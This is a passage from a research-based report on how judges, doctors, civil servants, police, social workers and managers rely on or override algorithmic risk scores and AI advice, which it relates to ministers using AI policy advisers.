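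Evidence from ordinary practice is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which some doctors received assessments from a chatbot before they saw real patients. If they had copied these assessments, their notes should have looked different from those of doctors who received none. The researchers could hardly tell the two sets of notes apart, and found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence that the doctors did not copy the assessments wholesale. It is weaker evidence about whether they would have caught a serious error, since they may have agreed with most of what the chatbot wrote or paid little attention to it.

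Doctors who use a reliable AI for a long time may lose some of the skill they need to check it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, before and after the centres introduced an AI that highlights suspicious growths. The share of these examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% within months, even though the doctors were experienced. The study was not a randomized trial, so changes in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain part of the decline.

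### From the clinic to the ministry

Experience protected the radiologists because they had spent years reading the same kind of image. Ministers seldom have such experience, because they move between portfolios and decide on subjects they have never studied. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI outputs more often than others do. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that doctors tended to use an AI's explanation to check their own thinking, while lay people were more likely to let it replace theirs.

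A minister is therefore likely to be more like the inexperienced mammogram readers, and the career specialists in her ministry more like the very experienced ones. A rail analyst who has worked on the same network for twenty years may see at once that the AI has mistaken four months of repairs for a loss of passengers. But she can help only if she sees the advice, and a minister with a chatbot on her phone can easily act without showing it to her. Even if the analyst does see it, the mammography results suggest that she will miss many plausible errors.

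According to the same review of medical education, people also defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify independently. A ministry can make checking easier by asking for advice in a form that staff can test piece by piece, with the passenger figures, their dates and the assumptions behind a forecast set out separately. The trial with citations suggests that staff also need to ask whether a source is right and still applies, as well as confirming that it exists and matches the text.

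It is harder to say whether ignoring good advice does as much harm in policy work. Because every case had a known diagnosis, the researchers could show that the AI outperformed doctors. A ministry has no known answer to check against when deciding whether the village should keep its railway, but for some work, such as forecasting passenger numbers, it could compare the accuracy of the AI and its own analysts. If the AI is much more accurate, the evidence from medicine suggests that analysts who adjust its forecasts will often make them worse.

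## Judges and risk scores

Judges who use risk scores resemble ministers and senior officials in that they may never learn whether they were right to overrule the advice. A doctor who overrules an AI can often find out later, but nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Like ministers and officials, judges also have wide discretion, weigh conflicting goals, and may face public anger over a single bad decision. American judges have had years of experience with algorithmic advice. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Pretrial Assessment Research Summary* (2023) cites a 2019 survey in which close to two-thirds of US jurisdictions used a risk tool for pretrial decisions.

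### How a score reaches the judge

Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can wait for trial at home. She may release him on a promise to return to court, or require cash bail, a sum he must deposit to leave jail. A pretrial risk score estimates how likely he is to miss court or commit a new crime in the meantime. A sentencing score estimates how likely a convicted person is to reoffend.

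American Constitution Society (2018) describes how developers build risk scores. They use past records to estimate how strongly facts such as age and criminal history correlate with the outcome they want to predict, and turn the correlations into points. Anyone whose total exceeds a cutoff counts as high risk. The jurisdiction attaches a recommendation to each level of risk, such as release for everyone at low risk, and usually leaves the final decision to the judge.

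The recommendation therefore contains a policy choice as well as a prediction. Two counties could agree on a defendant's risk and still make different recommendations, because one tolerates more risk. An AI policy adviser's recommendation to close a railway line also combines a forecast with a judgment about acceptable risk, but the adviser may not state the threshold it used.

### How often judges override

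New York City's tool recommended release without bail in 88% of the 251,917 cases from 2021 to 2023 that the Data Collaborative for Justice examined in *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*. Shang (2025) reports in *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?* that judges followed that recommendation in 51% of nonviolent felony cases and 30% of violent felony cases. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* also reports that judges frequently ignore these tools, and that the tools have therefore done little to reduce cash bail and detention.

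Judges also overrule people, so frequent overrides of risk scores do not prove algorithm aversion. *Judging Risk* cites a federal judge's finding that judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from the county pretrial services department's release recommendations up to 66% of the time.

Override rates also do not show how much a score influences judges, because a judge who rejects a recommendation may still move towards it by setting a lower bail than they otherwise would have. As with other measures of agreement, researchers also need to compare decisions made with the score to decisions made without it.

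### Kentucky's mandatory assessments

In 2011, a new Kentucky law made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions. Release without cash bail became the default for defendants at low or moderate risk, although judges could depart from it. The method of prediction stayed the same, so at least part of any change in judges' decisions came from the new default rather than from better information.

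Megan Stevenson, a law professor and economist, examined more than a million Kentucky cases in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). Judges changed their bail decisions significantly after the law took effect, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly, possibly because many of those who no longer had to pay bail could have paid it. Missed court dates and crimes by people awaiting trial also increased.

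The effect then faded as judges returned to their old habits. Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices* reports that more than half of the initial gain had disappeared by 2016. It also reports that changes in the law gave judges more leeway to ignore recommendations, so habit may not explain the whole decline. A study of only the first few months would have overestimated how much judges would defer in the long run. A ministry could make the same mistake if it measured its officials' reliance on an AI adviser only in the first month.

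### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia's legislature voted to abolish parole in 1994, which meant longer prison stays for violent offenders. *Assessing Risk* explains that the state adopted risk assessment to make room in prison for these offenders by keeping some nonviolent offenders out. In the early 2000s, Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines. A low score led to a recommendation of diversion, a punishment other than jail or prison. For sex offenders, a high score raised the upper end of the recommended sentence.

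*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) measured how recommendations based on risk scores affected sentencing by comparing offenders just below a cutoff with offenders just above it. The two groups posed almost the same risk, but only one received the recommendation, so the recommendation probably caused any jump in sentences at the cutoff. Nonviolent offenders who just qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Sex offenders just above their cutoff received sentences 34% longer than those just below.

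Judges paid attention to the scores, but they diverted fewer than half of the nonviolent offenders for whom the guidelines recommended diversion. Stevenson and Doleac also compared offenders eligible for risk assessment with those who were not, before and after the reform. Overall imprisonment of nonviolent offenders did not change, because shorter sentences for people with low scores offset longer ones for people with high scores. Reoffending should have fallen if the scores had helped judges identify dangerous offenders, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it did. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time. The published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), also reports no detectable gain in public safety.

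Judges departed from the tool's recommendations partly because they disagreed with its aim. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gave them high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. The reform raised young defendants' chance of imprisonment by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, compared with 15 points in a simulation where judges followed every recommendation. A judge who spares a 19-year-old prison may fully accept the prediction but think the defendant deserves another chance.

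The results for sex offenders suggest that advice can also provide political cover. Virginia's tool could only lengthen the sentences recommended for them, yet their actual sentences became shorter on average after the state introduced it. In interviews, many judges said that releasing someone who reoffends is worse for them than imprisoning someone who would not have. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected judges who wanted to be lenient, since they could point to a second opinion if something went wrong. This hypothesis fits the Canadian judges and lawyers who preferred risk software because it lowered their personal and professional risk. A minister might similarly cite an AI adviser's forecast to defend an unpopular decision she already wanted to make.

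### The trial in Dane County

The Virginia study compared different offenders or different years, whereas researchers in Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomized trial in real bail hearings from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. They tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses age and eight or so facts about criminal history to score, from 1 to 6, the risk of missing court and the risk of committing a new crime. It also flags a raised risk of violent crime. A local formula combines these results with other considerations to produce a recommendation.

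Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) report in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* that court staff calculated the assessment for every case but gave it to the court commissioner only if the case number was even. Commissioners are judicial officers who hold first hearings, though the early papers call them judges. The commissioners also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and lawyers sometimes told them about the defendant's job, family or earlier offences.

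In the first 1,891 cases, commissioners released about 75% of defendants without cash bail whether or not they saw the assessment. But this average hides shifts in both directions. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, give the figures from which the shares below follow:

| | Commissioner did not see it | Commissioner saw it |
| --- | --- | --- |
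| Imposed cash bail when the PSA recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Imposed cash bail when the PSA recommended release | 15% | 11% |
| Agreed with the PSA overall | 70% | 76% |

Commissioners agreed with the tool in three out of four cases when they saw its assessment (right-hand column), but they would have agreed with it in 70% of cases without seeing it (middle column). The right-hand column alone therefore overstates how often they deferred to the tool. On balance, the assessment changed perhaps one decision in eighteen, and commissioners who saw a recommendation for cash bail still rejected it almost half of the time.

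It is harder to establish whether these changes were improvements. If a commissioner demands bail, researchers cannot see how the defendant would have behaved without it, so they cannot count all of the commissioner's mistakes. Random assignment solves part of this problem. Suppose each half of a trial has the same unknown number of defendants who would stay out of trouble if released without bail. If commissioners release 600 of them without the score and 620 with it, the score has spared 20 people needless bail, whatever the unknown number is. Researchers can also directly count the released defendants who got into trouble in each half. From these two comparisons, they can tell whether the score reduced the number of errors, but not how many errors remain.

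Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement. They also estimated that commissioners would have imposed more needless bail if they had always followed the PSA. For violent crime, they preferred the commissioners' own decisions as long as one needless demand for bail was at least about a third as bad as one missed offender. Llama 3, a language model released in 2024, was also harsher than the commissioners when the researchers gave it the facts behind the PSA. Today's models are far more capable, but they would still need the police account and the lawyers' arguments to judge the same case fairly.

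*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) gives the final results for the full 30 months of the trial and reports a modest shift towards the recommendations. Among defendants who scored 5 for the risk of new crime, commissioners released 45% without cash bail when they saw the assessment and 58% when they did not. Across all defendants, 28% committed a new crime in cases where commissioners saw the assessment and 27% in cases where they did not, a difference that could easily be chance. Time in jail and missed court dates did not change significantly either.

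Danser and colleagues think the PSA predicted risk poorly in the county and that bail seldom affected behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would respond to bail. If they are right, even perfect advice could have prevented few crimes, so the lack of a benefit doesn't show that commissioners used the advice badly.

The trial may also have understated the tool's influence, because the commissioners saw scores in half of their cases and could have learned from them how to judge the rest. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulations based on the Dane County data to examine how an experiment's design can change the effect it measures.

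### Black and white defendants with similar scores

Even a score that treats people alike may lead to unequal decisions if judges follow it for some defendants and override it for others. In Kentucky, judges were more likely to ignore a recommendation to release a moderate-risk defendant if he was Black, according to 2019 research reported by Criminal Legal News. They appeared to read "moderate" as low risk for white defendants but as a warning for Black ones. Stevenson looked at who stayed in jail and found no effect on racial disparities after accounting for regional trends. Judges in rural, mostly white areas had changed their practice more than judges elsewhere, so a statewide comparison could wrongly suggest unequal treatment within each court.

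Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence of wider racial gaps across Virginia as a whole, but did find them in the courts where the scores had most influence. This was partly because judges there were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. The Dane County trial found no change in its measures of racial fairness. In New York, Shang reports that the tool recommended release at similar rates for all groups, but in violent felony cases judges released 43% of white defendants and 26% of Black defendants on a promise to return. Those figures do not account for differences between the cases, such as the charge or the strength of the evidence.

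In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen ran a controlled experiment in which online workers read descriptions of real defendants and predicted whether each would miss court or be arrested again. The defendants had all been released before trial, so the researchers knew whether each had done so. Some participants saw a risk score, but they predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone. They also could not reliably judge how accurate the algorithm or their own predictions were. This finding is relevant to Green's later criticism of policies that rely on human oversight.

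The score tended to raise participants' estimates of risk for Black defendants and lower them for white ones. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, cite Green and Chen's work as consistent with selective adherence. But the participants had no legal training, and their answers did not determine whether anyone was jailed, so the experiments are better evidence of how a bias can arise than of how common it is among judges.

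Officials could use AI advice on policy in the same uneven way. A minister might accept a forecast that a benefit for an unpopular group will encourage fraud, but question the method behind a similar forecast about a benefit for pensioners. To detect this, her ministry would have to compare how she treated similar advice about different groups, because her overall rate of agreement with the AI would not reveal it.

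### What legal professionals say and what they do

Judges who answer surveys tend to want help from algorithms while keeping control of their decisions. *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms* (Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 65% of 369 judges called AI useful against bias but said that it should never completely replace a judge's discretion. These answers do not show how much weight judges would give a particular recommendation.

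Kennedy and colleagues ran three experiments with 1,019 people who had worked in law or policing. In one, participants read short profiles of real defendants and estimated how likely each was to commit another felony within two years. They then saw another estimate and could revise their own. Everyone saw the same estimate, but the researchers attributed it at random to an algorithm, an experienced judge or a survey of people like the participant.

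Most participants (79%) gave the advice a weight below 0.5, meaning they stayed closer to their own view. Participants gave the algorithm about 6% more weight than the judge, and the judge about 12% more than the survey. Their explanations often did not match their behaviour. For example, one participant wrote that algorithms "aren't super reliable for human behaviors" after adopting the algorithm's estimates completely, while another called algorithms good but gave them no weight.

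How much participants relied on an algorithm depended on the task and the other source of advice. When deciding whether to issue a warrant based on a facial-recognition match, they relied on an algorithm more than on eyewitnesses or anonymous informants. When choosing a sentence, they relied on an algorithm about as much as on a judge, but less than on prosecutors and experienced probation officers. Few of them had likely encountered an algorithm that recommends sentences, so familiarity may explain part of the difference.

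This is some of the best evidence on whether legal professionals treat a machine's advice differently from a person's. But only 2.8% of the participants had been judges, too few to analyse separately. Weight on advice also does not show whether moving towards the advice made the estimates more accurate. The survey ended in November 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, so it cannot show how lawyers who now use chatbots every day would respond.

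### Are the overrides mistakes?

Judges' willingness to override risk scores is evidence against the idea that powerful people defer blindly to any automated advice. Some economists think judges make a serious error in the other direction by deferring too little. Stevenson and Doleac cite a 2018 simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which letting an algorithm decide whom to detain before trial reduced crime by up to 24% without increasing the jail population. If that estimate is right, judges who rely on their own judgment allow many crimes that they could have prevented.

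Stevenson and Doleac reply that such simulations may count a difference in goals as a failure of prediction. A judge who releases a high-risk teenager appears to have underestimated the risk, but she may not want to jail teenagers. Similarly, an official who rejects an AI's advice to close the railway may have misjudged the situation or may have different goals.

Disagreement over goals does not excuse every override, however. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) compared judges' overrides with the algorithm's recommendations by how well each served the goal of preventing misconduct before trial. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, apparently because they used relevant information that it lacked. In Dane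 County, by contrast, commissioners made fewer errors than they would have made by always following the PSA. The value of an override seems to depend on the quality of the tool and on what information the person has that the tool lacks.

None of the court studies can show how much of the judges' reliance was automation bias as defined earlier. To measure that, researchers would need to identify cases where the score was wrong and the judge had access to evidence of the error. A high-risk defendant's good behavior does not prove the score wrong, because most defendants with an accurate risk score of 40% will stay out of trouble. The Kentucky, Virginia and Dane County studies also did not test whether judges would have reacted the same way to identical advice from a probation officer.

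Judges have protections against over-reliance that a minister may lack. They make the same kind of decision repeatedly, and in Dane County the prosecution and the defence also saw the assessment and could dispute it. A risk assessment also gives only a number and a recommendation, while a chatbot can give reasons, answer objections and draft the announcement. A judge can reject a score of 5 out of 6 without refuting an argument, but an official who disagrees with a fluent three-page memo has to find the flaw in it or explain why she is ignoring it.

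## Civil servants, police officers and public managers

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether the source of advice changes how people treat it in public decisions, which the studies of real courts could not show. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands with 2,854 people, telling some that a score came from an algorithm and others that it came from human experts. The participants in the last experiment were 1,345 civil servants from ministries, local government, defence and the police.

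### Three teachers and a score

Participants imagined that they sat on the board of a Dutch secondary school. The school had hired three teachers for a trial year but could keep only two, so participants had to choose one to let go. A table showed a short written evaluation of each teacher by a human resources officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted how well the teacher would perform. The evaluation was positive for one teacher, mixed for another and negative for the third. All participants read that the scores had "an accuracy rate of 95%".

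The score and the written evaluation always conflicted, because the teacher with the lowest score, a 4, never had the negative evaluation. In some versions she had the best one. Anyone who let her go was therefore following the score against the written evidence. The researchers based this on the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job because of an algorithm's score despite a good record.

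Dutch school boards include parents and other volunteers, so ordinary citizens were realistic participants for the first two experiments. The table shows how many people let the lowest-scoring teacher go:

| | Score from an algorithm | Score from human experts | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% | 0.96 |
| 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% | 1.16 |
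| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% | 0.54 |

The odds ratio divides the odds that people follow the algorithm by the odds that they follow the human experts. In the February 2020 experiment, it is (11.5 / 88.5) / (11.9 / 88.1) = 0.96. A ratio of 1 would mean the source made no difference, and automation bias, as Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested it, would produce one above 1.

Neither experiment with citizens found a significant difference between how often people followed an algorithm and how often they followed human experts. About four in five citizens chose to let go of the teacher with the worst written evaluation, whatever the source of the score. The two experiments combined gave an odds ratio of 1.07 (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 1.48). Since 10.5% of people followed the human experts, that interval is consistent with about 8% to 15% following an algorithm. The results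 rule out a large preference for machines in this task, but not a modest one.

Even these low percentages may overstate the score's influence, because some of the people who seemed to follow it may have answered carelessly. In February 2020, 11.2% of the citizens who saw an algorithm's score chose to dismiss the teacher who had neither the lowest score nor the worst evaluation. Some of them may also have been careless, and others may have wanted a compromise between the score and the evaluation.

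### When the teacher had a Moroccan name

An overall average can hide selective adherence to advice that fits people's existing beliefs. Earlier research had found that officials give more weight to information that supports their beliefs. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expected officials to treat advice about people the same way, accepting a low score more readily if it matched a stereotype.

They also expected algorithms to make this worse. People may feel less responsible for a decision when a machine seems to be in charge, and a score that looks objective can make a prejudiced decision seem legitimate.

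To test this, the researchers changed the lowest-scoring teacher's surname for some participants in the March 2020 experiment, from a typical Dutch one to El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people with a Moroccan background. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% let her go when she had the Moroccan name and 8.6% when she had a Dutch one, an odds ratio of 1.50.

This is suggestive but fairly weak evidence. If participants had treated both names alike, about 14 fewer people would have let El Amrani go. The difference is statistically significant in a test that looks only for an effect in the predicted direction (p = 0.04), but not in the usual two-sided test (p = 0.08). The first test is justified because the researchers registered their prediction in advance. People often hide their prejudices in surveys, though, so the effect could be larger in real decisions.

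The results did not support the idea that algorithms make selective adherence worse. The name raised the share who followed the algorithm from 10.6% to 11.6%, and the share who followed the human experts from 6.2% to 12.9%. The difference between these two effects could be due to chance, but it is in the opposite direction from the one predicted.

Selective adherence makes human oversight less useful where it matters most. A minister who already thinks that rural railways waste money is unlikely to question an AI adviser that underestimates their benefits, even if she often overrides its other advice.

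### The childcare benefits scandal

The civil servants took part in February 2021, a few weeks after the Dutch government resigned over a scandal that involved an algorithm. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the tax authorities, who also pay childcare benefits, introduced a "risk classification model" in 2013. The model scored applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate, and it kept learning from past cases. It treated the lack of Dutch citizenship as a risk factor, so applicants without Dutch citizenship received higher scores.

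Officials checked the high-risk applications by hand, but they could not see what information had produced a score. When the model selected parents, the authorities suspended their benefits and investigated them. Officials could treat a family as fraudsters over a missing signature or a late payment and demand all the money back at once, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. When parents asked what they had done wrong, they often got no answer.

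The authorities also had a financial reason to be harsh, because they had to recover enough money to pay for their fraud detection. They falsely accused tens of thousands of parents. Some families lost their homes, and others broke up under the strain. The scandal became public in 2018, and a parliamentary report in December 2020 called it an "unprecedented injustice".

Amnesty International stresses that the algorithm was only one part of the scandal, along with harsh rules and rigid interpretations of the law. Automation bias may have contributed, since officials had the families' files and could have noticed that the mistakes were innocent. But an official who distrusted the score would still have worked under rules that severely punished a missing signature.

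Alon-Barkat and Busuioc see the scandal as an example of selective adherence. The Dutch data protection authority ruled that both the automated selection and the officials' investigations were discriminatory. On this reading, officials had little reason to question a biased score because they shared its bias. This fits the known facts, but to confirm it, researchers would have to compare how officials treated families of different nationalities who had the same score.

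### How the civil servants answered

The civil servants did the same task as the citizens, with opposite results for the Moroccan name. The table gives the share of participants of Dutch descent who let the lowest-scoring teacher go:

| | Dutch name | Moroccan name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Citizens, score from an algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Citizens, score from human experts | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants, score from an algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
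| Civil servants, score from human experts | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Across both sources of advice, the algorithm and the human experts, 5.0% of the civil servants let the teacher go when she had a Moroccan name and 8.3% did when she had a Dutch one (an odds ratio of 0.57). They were also significantly less likely to follow the algorithm than to follow the human experts.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc consider three explanations for the lack of selective adherence. Training and experience may have taught civil servants to set prejudice aside, but other studies have found discrimination among highly educated officials. The civil servants may also have given the answers they thought looked best, especially as the survey panel was linked to the government. The researchers think the most likely explanation is that the scandal had made civil servants genuinely more alert to discrimination and the risks of algorithms.

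Some of their data support this. When asked for an example of a public body using algorithms, 33% of the civil servants mentioned the scandal, and many of them criticised it. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the human experts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The distrust of algorithms was therefore clearest among people who already knew that public bodies used them.

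The scandal is a plausible explanation, but the experiment did not test it. Nobody had given civil servants the same task before the scandal, so the comparison is between civil servants in 2021 and citizens in 2020. People who know about government algorithms may also differ from their colleagues in other ways, and a real difference is harder to detect in a group of 498 than in the full sample.

If this is correct, a public failure can make officials more careful, though the researchers could not tell for how long. More caution is not always better. The civil servants became wary of an algorithm they had just read was 95% accurate, because a different algorithm had done harm. A ministry that suffers one embarrassing AI error might likewise start to ignore good advice from a better system.

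### Limits of the teacher experiments

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared the algorithm with human experts, so they could test whether people defer to machines in particular, but not whether they defer too much to both. If 60% of participants had followed the score whether it came from an algorithm or from consultants, the odds ratio would have been 1 and the test would have found no automation bias, even though most participants had disregarded the written evidence. In fact only about one participant in ten followed the score from either source, so the test missed little deference of this kind. Other tasks can produce more of it. Wrong advice misled Gaube's doctors whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human.

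The experiment also made the contrary evidence unusually easy to find by putting it beside the score in a small table. The students in the flight task, by contrast, had to remember to check their gauges, and an official may have to request a file from another department. The teacher experiments tested for what Jovchevski and colleagues call strong automation bias, which is following a score even after seeing evidence against it. The experiments could not test whether people would have looked for that evidence themselves.

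It is also unclear who was right. The written evaluations came with no accuracy figure, so a participant who believed the 95% claim had some reason to follow the score. By that standard, most participants may have relied on it too little. Perhaps they did not believe the claim. They may also have thought it unfair to dismiss a teacher with a good record because of a number that nobody had explained to her. Ministers often face objections about fairness, and making the AI more accurate would not resolve them.

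Finally, participants made only one decision and had no experience with the system. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest this may explain why their results differ from those in aviation and medicine, where people have used reliable automation for years. They warn that officials may defer more as they get used to systems that perform well.

### Child protection workers

A field trial in an American county fills some of these gaps, because it included decisions made without the algorithm and the workers had to look up the other evidence themselves. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied how social workers respond to reports of possible child abuse or neglect. Teams of about six meet each weekday morning, look up each family's records and decide within minutes whether to send an investigator. They investigate about 30% of the reports.

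The algorithm used past child protection records to score, from 1 to 20, the risk that the authorities would remove each child from home within two years. The teams could consult this score for a random selection of the 4,681 reports, and did so in at least 73% of decisions.

With the score, the teams investigated the same share of families as without it, but they chose better which families to investigate. The share of children who later went to hospital with injuries fell by 6 percentage points, or 29%. The workers investigated high-scoring children no more often than before, so the improvement did not come from obeying the score. They correctly identified some high-scoring children who were in little danger.

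The teams' written notes suggest that the score helped because workers who had it paid more attention to the new allegation, to every child in the family and to which adult had custody. Grimon and Mills think that the score saved workers from piecing together the family's history, which left more time for evidence that the algorithm lacked. This is the opposite of automation bias, because the advice led people to examine the other evidence more closely.

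The score also seems to have reduced the workers' own bias. Without it, they investigated Black children much more often than other children with similar risk factors, but with it they investigated low-scoring children at about the same rate whether or not the children were Black. Grimon and Mills found no measurable increase in harm when workers had the score. They also estimate that the workers and the algorithm together did at least as well as the algorithm could have done alone, though this estimate is imprecise.

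These workers had advantages that many users of AI advice lack. They had helped to design the tool and knew what information it used and left out. The score covered only the past, so it was obvious that a team still had to consider the latest allegation. An AI policy adviser that produces a complete memo on the railway line leaves the official no such obvious gap to fill. She might do better to ask it for one part of the analysis, such as a summary of past closures, and judge the current case herself.

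Other evidence from child protection is mixed. For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026), Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues read word-for-word transcripts of discussions among caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado. The caseworkers paid attention only to very high or very low scores. When a score conflicted with their decision, they said the algorithm relied too much on old records or did not account for the context. They seldom changed their decision to match the score, although they had no objection to algorithms in principle.

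Their criticisms of the algorithm may well have been correct, since it did lack context. But a criticism that applies to every score cannot show that a particular score is wrong. If people raise it only when they disagree with the result, they can use it to reject any advice they dislike. An official can do the same with an AI adviser by questioning the chatbot's reliability only when she disagrees with its answer.

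*Routinized Deference* (2025) argues for the opposite conclusion, that child protection workers under time pressure default to the algorithm's recommendation. It compares American agencies before and after they adopted algorithmic tools, using national data from 2010 to 2023. Adoption did not increase the number of investigations, and the share that confirmed abuse or neglect fell substantially. This fall could mean that workers stopped thinking about individual cases and chose worse ones to investigate. However, national statistics do not record what workers thought of the scores, and agencies may have changed other practices when they adopted the tools. The trial and the transcripts give more direct evidence of how workers used the scores, but they come from a few agencies that allowed researchers to watch closely.

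### Police officers and escape routes

Police officers, unlike the citizens on an imaginary school board, can compare an AI's advice with their professional experience. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave 124 Dutch officers a task familiar from training and often from practice. The officers read about a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing, and chose which of two locations to go to to intercept the fleeing suspects. A mock AI system, based on one that the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the two.

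The researchers had interviewed officers beforehand to learn which location they would normally prefer. After a cash-machine robbery, for example, officers expect the robbers to head for the motorway in a fast car. The AI randomly recommended either the location officers would normally prefer or the other one. For some officers, it added a short reason.

Officers rated their trust in the recommendations on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was about 5.3 for recommendations that matched their professional judgment, 4.7 for conflicting ones without a reason, and 5.0 for conflicting ones with a reason. Matching their judgment had a statistically significant effect on trust, but adding a reason did not. Officers were more likely to follow recommendations they trusted more.

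Selten and colleagues conclude that police officers are more prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already thinks, than to automation bias. In their view, officers may therefore correct an AI that makes an obvious mistake, but they will not correct one that shares their prejudices. An accurate AI may also fail to change the mind of an officer who is wrong.

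The figures support a more modest conclusion. Officers rated their trust in even the conflicting advice above the midpoint of the scale, so they hardly dismissed it. The link between trust and behaviour was also weak. Each extra point of trust went with about 28% higher odds of following the advice, so the gap of roughly 0.4 points between matching and conflicting advice would change those odds by only about 10%. The researchers' analysis also excluded a group that received no recommendation, so it does not show how often the AI changed an officer's decision.

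Trusting advice more when it fits one's own judgment isn't always a bias, either. An officer who has seen many robbers flee by motorway has good reason to doubt an AI that sends her elsewhere, but the teacher's surname was no evidence of how well she taught. So when an official rejects an AI's forecast, it matters whether she knows something relevant, such as how the last three closures turned out, or only dislikes the conclusion.

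How freely officials can use such knowledge depends on their organisation. Selten and colleagues cite research on similar crime-prediction systems, in which Dutch police treated theirs as a "helping hand", while German officers could not depart as easily from their system's recommendations. An experiment that lets every participant choose freely cannot measure deference that comes from workplace rules.

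### Managers who hire

Public managers probably resemble senior officials more than police officers do, because they supervise others and answer for the results. Keppeler, Borchert and colleagues (2025), in *How ensembling AI and public managers improves decision-making*, studied how such managers use advice about job candidates. They propose that a manager and an AI assess each candidate separately and that the organisation then combine the two assessments, for instance by averaging them. In an exploratory analysis, they compared managers' and an AI's assessments of 695 profiles of real candidates, and the results suggested that combining the assessments could reduce ethnic bias.

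In a separate experiment, 538 public managers made four judgments each. They gave equal weight to advice from an AI and advice from a human, as Dutch citizens also did. When reminded that discrimination in hiring is unlawful, the managers may have given the AI's advice more weight than the human's.

The managers gave both advisers equal weight, but they could still have given both too much influence or too little. Treating the two as equals makes sense for the decisions Keppeler and colleagues have in mind, where neither people nor AI has a clear advantage, but not where the AI is clearly more accurate.

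Combining judgments also helps only if the human and the AI make different mistakes. An AI trained on a ministry's past hiring decisions may have picked up the prejudices of the managers who made them, and averaging its judgment with a manager's would not remove a prejudice they share.

The managers' response to the legal reminder is understandable if they think AI is neutral, but other research suggests that people are poor at noticing when it is not. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with résumés from equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men. The researchers varied the racial bias in a language model's recommendations, and people's choices tended to mirror it. OECD's *Future directions for BPA*, a chapter on behavioural research in public administration, cites a 2025 European Union study in which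 people followed an unfair AI's hiring advice as often as a fair one's.

These results seem to conflict with the teacher experiments, in which most people overrode the score, probably because they also had a written evaluation of each teacher that contradicted it. When candidates are equally qualified, nothing in a single file shows that the AI is wrong, and a recommendation to hire the white candidate looks as reasonable as any other. The AI's racial bias becomes visible only across many decisions, so a manager who accepts one such recommendation has no contrary evidence to ignore and may not be showing automation bias.

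Most of the officials in this research saw a score or a one-line recommendation, whereas many civil servants now work with language models that write whole analyses. The OECD chapter cites a 2023 experiment at Boston Consulting Group in which staff who used AI worked 25% faster and completed 12% more tasks. On tasks beyond the AI's abilities, however, they made more mistakes than colleagues who worked without it. Today's models can do far more, but users still have to recognise which tasks are beyond a model's abilities.

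The OECD chapter also describes a British toolkit meant to reduce over-reliance on AI in government. It was written by the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, and advises teams to have a diverse group review and challenge AI output. The Cabinet Office tested the toolkit on Assist, a language-model tool that more than 200 government teams use, and concluded that risks such as staff blindly following AI advice were common but preventable. This test is closer to the daily work of a ministry than the teacher experiments are. But the chapter does not report how often staff followed wrong advice before and after they used the toolkit, which a ministry would need to know before relying on it.

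## Cadets and crisis professionals

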